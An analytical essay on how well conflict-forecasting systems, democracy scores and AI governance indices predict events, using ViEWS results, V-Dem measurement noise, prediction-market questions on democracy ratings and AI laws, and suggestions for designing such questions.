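A fair test would train the model and make each forecast using only the edition available for download on the day of the forecast. For V-Dem, this would rule out the first years of the test period. The data would also include mistakes that publishers later correct, just as a real forecaster's data do.

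ViEWS, a conflict early-warning system run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, began publishing monthly forecasts for Africa in July 2018. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) compared the forecasts published up to December 2019 with what then happened, and found them roughly as accurate as earlier tests on past data had suggested. This is strong evidence for forecasts one or two months ahead but much weaker evidence for longer periods, because there were 18 forecasts made one month ahead to check but only one made 18 months ahead.

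ViEWS's forecast risk for Ghana once rose because of a reporting error in the conflict data. The data's compilers later corrected the error, but ViEWS kept the original entry in its records so that outsiders could see what the forecasters had used. Rerunning the forecast with the corrected data would have removed the false alarm.

### What V-Dem adds to conflict history

ViEWS is also the best place to test how much democracy scores improve a forecast, because it predicts deaths in armed conflict, which V-Dem's coders don't rate. In a forecasting competition that ViEWS held in 2020, the research teams had difficulty beating the obvious baseline, a forecast that next month will look like this month.

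ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) compares many models of monthly deaths per country in Africa and the Middle East. The table below shows random forest models that use different data. The simple version uses last month's deaths, the time since earlier violence, and population. The V-Dem version adds about 60 variables, mostly from V-Dem and the World Bank. The figures are average squared errors in the logarithm of deaths, so lower is better.

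| Months ahead | Simple version | Detailed conflict history | V-Dem version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.86 |
| 36 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Adding the political and economic data made the forecasts worse at every horizon except one month. The error of 1.86 looks like an outlier, since other methods using V-Dem data had errors of 0.55 to 0.60 at 12 months. But those methods also did worse than the best models that used only conflict history. When the ViEWS team took an unweighted average of all its models, removing the ones built on V-Dem or World Bank data mostly improved the result.

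The team also looked at what drives its combined forecasts. Recent deaths alone accounted for 91% of the variation in the forecasts for six months ahead, while a model using only V-Dem's liberal democracy score and infant mortality accounted for 17%. A forecaster who knew only the number of recent deaths could therefore have reproduced most of the full system's predictions, though these percentages don't measure how accurate the predictions were.

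V-Dem's coders rate a whole country once a year, and most countries' scores barely move, so the scores can't show in which month or district fighting will start. Von der Maase (2025) makes this argument in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* and tests a neural network that uses only past violence. He divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and forecast conflict involving governments for 2016 to 2018. On average precision, a measure much like the one V-Dem used, his network scored 0.304. The 2020 ViEWS system, which used political and economic data as well as conflict history, scored 0.272, and a "no change" forecast scored 0.13.

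His result shows that a system without any political scores can compete with one that has many. It is not a clean test of democracy scores, though, because the two systems also use different algorithms. His network also did worse than ViEWS on two other measures, and worse than "no change" on one of them, the Brier score.

More recent work has questioned how much ViEWS improves on forecasts based only on past conflict. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, and its map closely resembled the previous year's deaths. Only seven squares had that many deaths, so its precision was at most 37%. The developers of a rival model chose this single example, but it illustrates why researchers now compare their models with a place's past conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction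 Challenge* (2024) included baselines that forecast no deaths anywhere, repeated the last observed value, or drew on the previous 12 months. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) also tests its forecasts against baselines taken from each place's conflict history.

The choice of unit can change how hard a baseline is to beat. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports conflict deaths in 77 countries, 40% of all countries, between August 2024 and July 2025. In the older ViEWS data, 99.6% of monthly figures for small grid squares were zero. A forecast of "no deaths" would therefore be wrong for two in five countries over a year but right for almost every square in a given month.

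Political scores have the best chance of improving conflict forecasts for countries that have been peaceful for decades, where conflict history is least useful. Hegre and colleagues found that models built on slow-changing conditions, such as institutions and the economy, did well at forecasting new conflicts, particularly one to three years ahead. They combined 16 models for their country forecasts and kept the V-Dem model because removing it did not clearly improve the results. At 36 months, though, the model built on World Bank data was the most important.

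## Forecasting AI governance from scores

People who want to forecast with AI governance scores hope that measures of institutions will help them as much as they helped ViEWS forecast new conflicts. They expect a country with trained officials, a funded regulator and a worked-out strategy to be better able to pass and enforce an AI law. On this view, a score measures preparation and capacity that daily news misses, and comparing two editions of an index shows which way a country is heading.

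Sceptics think the scores describe AI governance but can't forecast it. The Global Index on Responsible AI and the AGILE Index have two editions each, so there is only one change per country to study, and both publishers altered their methods between editions. Publication is also slow. The Global Index's latest results came out most of a year after its evidence cutoff.

### How much of a change is real

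Suppose that scores have a variance of 1 across countries in each edition, and that the errors in the two editions are independent. Let $\rho$ be the score's reliability in the statistical sense, meaning the share of its variance that reflects true differences between countries, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two editions. The observed changes then have a variance of $2(1-r)$, of which errors contribute $2(1-\rho)$. The share of the variation in changes that is real is therefore

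$$1 - \frac{2(1-\rho)}{2(1-r)} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}.$$

Changes in a country's score can be much less reliable than the score itself. Suppose an index has a reliability of 0.90, which would please most publishers. Countries change slowly, so the correlation between editions is also high. If it is 0.85, the reliability of a change is only $(0.90 - 0.85)/(1 - 0.85) \approx 0.33$.

On a 100-point scale where countries' scores have a standard deviation of 20, a country's score would typically move by about 11 points between editions. Errors alone would move it by about 9 points, and real change alone by about 6. If a country gains 9 points while the average score stays the same, the best estimate of its real gain is 3 points.

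The formula is too pessimistic if errors persist, because an error that appears in both editions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. V-Dem benefits because most of its coders return each year. An index that hires one researcher per country for each edition benefits much less if the researcher changes.

These figures support forecasts of levels better. With a correlation of 0.85, a country near the top of one edition will probably be near the top of the next. But forecasters rarely want to know whether the leading countries will stay in the lead.

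Noise in the scores also limits what a test can show. Suppose that real improvement in governance has a correlation of 0.3 with some later outcome, such as how many enforcement cases a regulator opens. Noise would shrink the correlation between the observed change and that outcome to $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.33} \approx 0.17$. A study would then need about 260 countries for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 85 if the scores had no error. There are fewer than 260 countries, so a study using two editions of a global index can't reach that power, even if the scores do predict the outcome.

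### When noise decides the answer

Forecasting platforms often turn an index into a yes-or-no question with a threshold, such as whether a score will rise by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each edition and the country doesn't change at all. The chance of a "yes" is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.04}{0.05\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.29.$$

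Even a forecaster who was certain that nothing had changed should therefore put the chance of a "yes" at 29%. The table gives this chance for other true changes and for a higher threshold.

| True change | Rise of more than 0.04 | Rise of more than 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 4% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.08 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.12 | 87% | 50% |

Such a question is also a poor way to tell good forecasters from bad ones. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If nothing has really changed, a forecaster who correctly says 29% would expect a score of about 0.20, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

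An error of 0.05 is realistic. In the release statement for its 2026 data, V-Dem puts the United States at 0.74 for electoral democracy in 2025, with a 68% interval from 0.69 to 0.79. Spurious rises would be rarer if errors persisted from one year to the next. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two years' errors, the chance of a spurious rise above 0.04 would fall from 29% to about 10%.

The US decline in 2025 was far larger than this noise. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the country fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025. If the 2024 score was equally uncertain and the errors were independent, the probability that the decline was real is about 99%. The probability is about 92% for the electoral democracy score, which fell from 0.84 to 0.74. No other country's liberal democracy score fell by more than about 0.06, and with the same uncertainty,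 the probability that a drop of that size is real is only about 78%.

Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year fall in liberal democracy than this one, so a forecaster relying on that base rate would have put the chance of such a drop at about 1 in 700. The codebook would have been more useful for forecasting the electoral score. V-Dem's coders rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 elections, which limited how far it could fall. The 2026 midterms will give the coders new elections to rate.

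### Questions that turned on democracy ratings

Freedom House lowered the United States' score from 84 to 81 in its 2026 edition. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had a market titled *US Freedom House score declines by 3+ points in 2026 report*. The 3-point fall met the condition in the title, but the market's criteria required a score of 80 or below, a fall of at least 4 points, so the answer under the criteria was "no".

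Traders had put the chance at 75%. They probably did expect a bigger fall, rather than just going by the title, because Manifold's *US freedom index at 80 or less in 2026?*, which had no such contradiction, stood at 76%. Both markets were tiny, though. A score one point lower on one of Freedom House's 25 questions would have made the traders right.

Another Manifold market is about whether V-Dem will still class the United States as a liberal democracy at the end of Donald Trump's term. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* (2025), a forum post that collected such forecasts, recorded 61% for 8 October 2025. Its sequel, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), gives 69% for the same day and 40% for 5 March 2026. A commenter disputed another of the sequel's October figures, so its numbers should be treated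 with some caution. The sequel also reports that a mere proposal to change the market's criteria lowered the probability by 18 percentage points, more than half the size of the 29-point fall over those five months.

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) has since dropped the United States from its list of liberal democracies, for the first time in over 50 years. That doesn't resolve the market, because the country could regain the label before the term ends.

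The wording of a date can matter a lot in a forecasting question. Metaculus, a site that scores forecasts without betting, asked in *What will be the total aggregate score given to Russia* (2022) about the score that Freedom House would give "in 2023". That could mean the edition published in 2023, which covers 2022, or the edition covering 2023. The 36 forecasters settled on 13.2 points, and Metaculus annulled the question.

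The title of Metaculus' *Will Israel still be rated "Free" in the Freedom in the World* (2023) gives both the edition and the year it covers. The crowd's final forecast was a 75% chance that Israel would keep its rating, which it did. The crowd's baseline score was 33.4, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A constant forecast of about 63% would have earned the same score, so the crowd was probably less confident earlier.

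In *What will the global average Democracy Index score be for 2021?*, a question by the Metaculus user Cato (2021), users forecast the average of the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which rates countries from 0 to 10. The crowd forecast 5.35 and the result was 5.28. The error was only 0.07, but the 2020 average had been 5.37, so the crowd predicted a fall of 0.02 when the actual fall was 0.09.

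### Questions that turned on an AI law

No question in these examples resolves on an AI governance index. Forecasters interested in AI policy mostly bet on laws and orders. These ought to be easier to settle than index scores, but question writers, like database compilers, have to decide what counts as AI regulation, and their definitions differ.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* could resolve "yes" only if a statute with binding requirements specific to AI was enacted. The initiative said in advance that the Take It Down Act, on fake intimate images, didn't regulate AI systems. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no qualifying law passed. If any law with AI provisions had qualified, such a question would probably have resolved "yes" in most years, since Stanford HAI counts 25 federal AI laws between 2016 and 2025.

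Three questions about 2026 sound alike. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* drew 820 forecasters. Manifold has a question with the same title that quotes the Metaculus criteria and copies its resolution. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reproduces the rules of a market on Kalshi, an American exchange, and Struct reproduces the rules of a market on Polymarket, a betting site.

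| Platform and deadline | What had to happen | Could an executive order count? | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, end of 2025 | A law with binding requirements specific to AI | No | 1% at the close |
| Metaculus, end of 2026 | A new safety requirement that depends on a model's general capability | Yes | 21% in late July |
| Kalshi, end of 2026 | A law restricting products that use large language models | No | 32% |
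| Polymarket, end of June 2026 | A federal review process for the public release of new models | Yes | About 25% |

Averaging these percentages into a "chance of US AI regulation" would give a meaningless number. A ban on chatbots in one kind of business could satisfy Kalshi's rules but not Metaculus's, because the ban would depend on how a model is used and not on its capability.

New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to write safety protocols and follow them, caused the most instructive dispute. Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* (2025) allowed for a weakened bill but not for "a fundamentally different bill". In December 2025 the governor signed a version that was closer to California's SB 53 than the original, and people disagreed about whether it was still the same bill.

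The market's creator sold their position to have no stake in the answer, and waited for the final text. The creator then gave the original act, the final act and the criteria to two AI models, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and planned to poll colleagues if the models disagreed. Both models' answers were that the act had become law, and the market resolved that way on 9 January. This was a sensible procedure, and the creator announced it beforehand. But it turned a legal fact into a coding decision with two coders, and models from different companies can misread a text in the same way.

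Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) avoided most of these problems by closing when the governor signed or vetoed the bill. At one point the crowd forecast was 58.8%, up from about 31% a day earlier. Forecasters were reacting to news about the bill, which they could not have got from an annual score.

Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) was harder to resolve. Congress considered penalising states that regulate AI, and the market's creator had to decide when a penalty amounts to a "de facto ban". They said that $500 million per state would not be enough and that $40 billion might be, but it was unclear how they would treat amounts in between. On 1 July 2025 the creator reversed the market's resolution and closed it while working out the details.

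Final forecasts can overstate forecasting skill, because the answer is often nearly public by the time they are made. Schoenegger (2021) asked Metaculus users when the EU's AI Act would pass. The crowd's final forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date. The last forecasts on such a question can draw on the EU's own timetable, so this accuracy is much less impressive than it would have been in December 2021, when the question opened. A fair test of governance scores would grade forecasts made a year or two before the event.

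### Three events that a score might have foreseen

According to Forkast (2026), the regulation amending the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the main deadline for the rules on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) attributes the delays to governments that had not yet designated national authorities and to late technical standards.

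The AGILE Index pointed in the wrong direction because it gave countries under the Act full marks for legislation, and having a law is little evidence that anyone is ready to enforce it.

A simple count of the member states that had designated their authorities would have been a better predictor of the delay to the EU AI Act. The deadline for designating them was 2 August 2025, and Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 states had fully done so by June 2026. The Commission had already proposed the delay in November 2025, but anyone could have made the same count that autumn. Forkast calls the missing authorities the primary reason for the delay, which is probably too strong, because the EU also wanted to reduce the burden on companies. In the trade press, Bertuzzi (2025) had already described open discussion of a delay on 6 August 2025, in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI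 Act*.

National scores were the wrong tool for forecasting US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Each index gives the United States a single score, and Zeng and colleagues lowered theirs because of the country's looser approach to legislation. A forecaster who took that as a sign of fewer rules would have been roughly right about the federal government and wrong about California and New York. State of AI reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The useful signal was the bill's progress through the legislature, where both chambers had passed it in June.

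The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was the hardest to foresee. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treated as evidence that the administration had little desire to regulate the industry. According to a reconstruction by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took a security finding to the Treasury secretary on 11 June. The next afternoon the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

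The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the ban on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 had returned. The episode lasted 18 days, and an annual index could at best have suggested that such an intervention was likely at some point.

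Nothing in the indices pointed to the restriction. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall safety grade in December 2025, and six months later Anthropic was the company the government restricted. The grade measures a company's practices, not its political risk, so the restriction doesn't count against it. But an investor who treated a good safety score as protection against government action would have been wrong.

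Expert forecasters came closer. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, closed on 10 June, two days before the order. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Those who expected early action cited Anthropic's own decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model.

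The government's action didn't count because it came after the models' release. The institute said it would watch whether later action on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met its criteria. The Metaculus question has a similar gap. The administration's most forceful act on AI that summer was a Commerce Department letter, which is neither a statute nor an executive order, so the question apparently stayed open at 21%.

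Databases recorded this period after the fact. ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) lists the 2 June order among 67 documents that AGORA had added in four months. AGORA is therefore a good source for checking which documents exist, but it doesn't help forecast an order that takes a day to write.

Three events are too few to estimate how often scores fail. A proper check would also include countries and companies where no such event happened, to count false alarms.

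### What works now, and what would work better

Forecasters can already use scores as a starting point for predicting a country's level of AI governance, and the evidence behind the scores as a checklist. Knowing whether a country has a designated regulator, a draft law or a budget is more useful than knowing its total score, because those facts directly affect what it can do next.

An index can also serve as a resolution source when the threshold is far from the current score. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will class as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are in that category now. The median expert expected roughly no change, but gave a 25% chance of at least four of the ten being authoritarian if AI progresses rapidly. The large democracies all score far above the boundary, so small rating errors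 won't move any of them across it. The bigger risk is that the index changes its categories or stops being published before 2040.

Whoever writes a question on an AI governance index should therefore:

- put the same number in the title and the criteria;
- name the edition, the year it covers, and what happens if the publisher corrects it;
- if the question is about a change between editions, set the threshold at 2.4 times the score's standard error or more, which keeps false alarms below 5% when nothing has changed;
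- name the people who will settle disputes before there are any.

Only publishers can supply the standard error, which they can estimate by having a second coder score a sample of countries. They should also date every answer and keep old versions available for later tests.

Forecasters could instead ask about events rather than scores. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* does this for democracy, with 39 indicators chosen by the political scientists of Bright Line Watch, each about a specific observable event within a two-year period. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* argues that existing indices rely too much on expert opinion to convince a sceptic, even though most accusations of bias against them are weak. An equivalent for AI might include questions on whether a regulator will fine a developer for breaking its safety framework, or whether a government will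 block a model before release.

This design still depends on experts to choose the events. Metaculus also filled in past values for questions written later. Someone who writes questions in 2026 knows what has recently gone wrong and will naturally ask about it, so earlier years may look calmer than they felt at the time. An AI version's values should count only from the day its questions are public.

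The AI Act's deadline for designating authorities offers an easy test of whether scores show preparation. The first Global Index scored laws and government actions separately in 2024, before that deadline. If the gap between the two scores reflects poor preparation, it should be larger in the 18 member states that missed the deadline than in the nine that met it. With groups this small, the result would be clearly better than chance only if the late country had the larger gap in at least 74% of the pairs of one late and one punctual country. National income could be tested as a rival predictor, since richer governments usually have more staff.

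The Forecasting Research Institute could run a better test with its expert panel. It could show the latest governance scores to a random half of the experts, ask all of them to forecast the same laws and enforcement actions over the next two years, and compare the two groups' Brier scores. The test could start before the next editions appear, and neither changes of method nor hindsight could affect the result.
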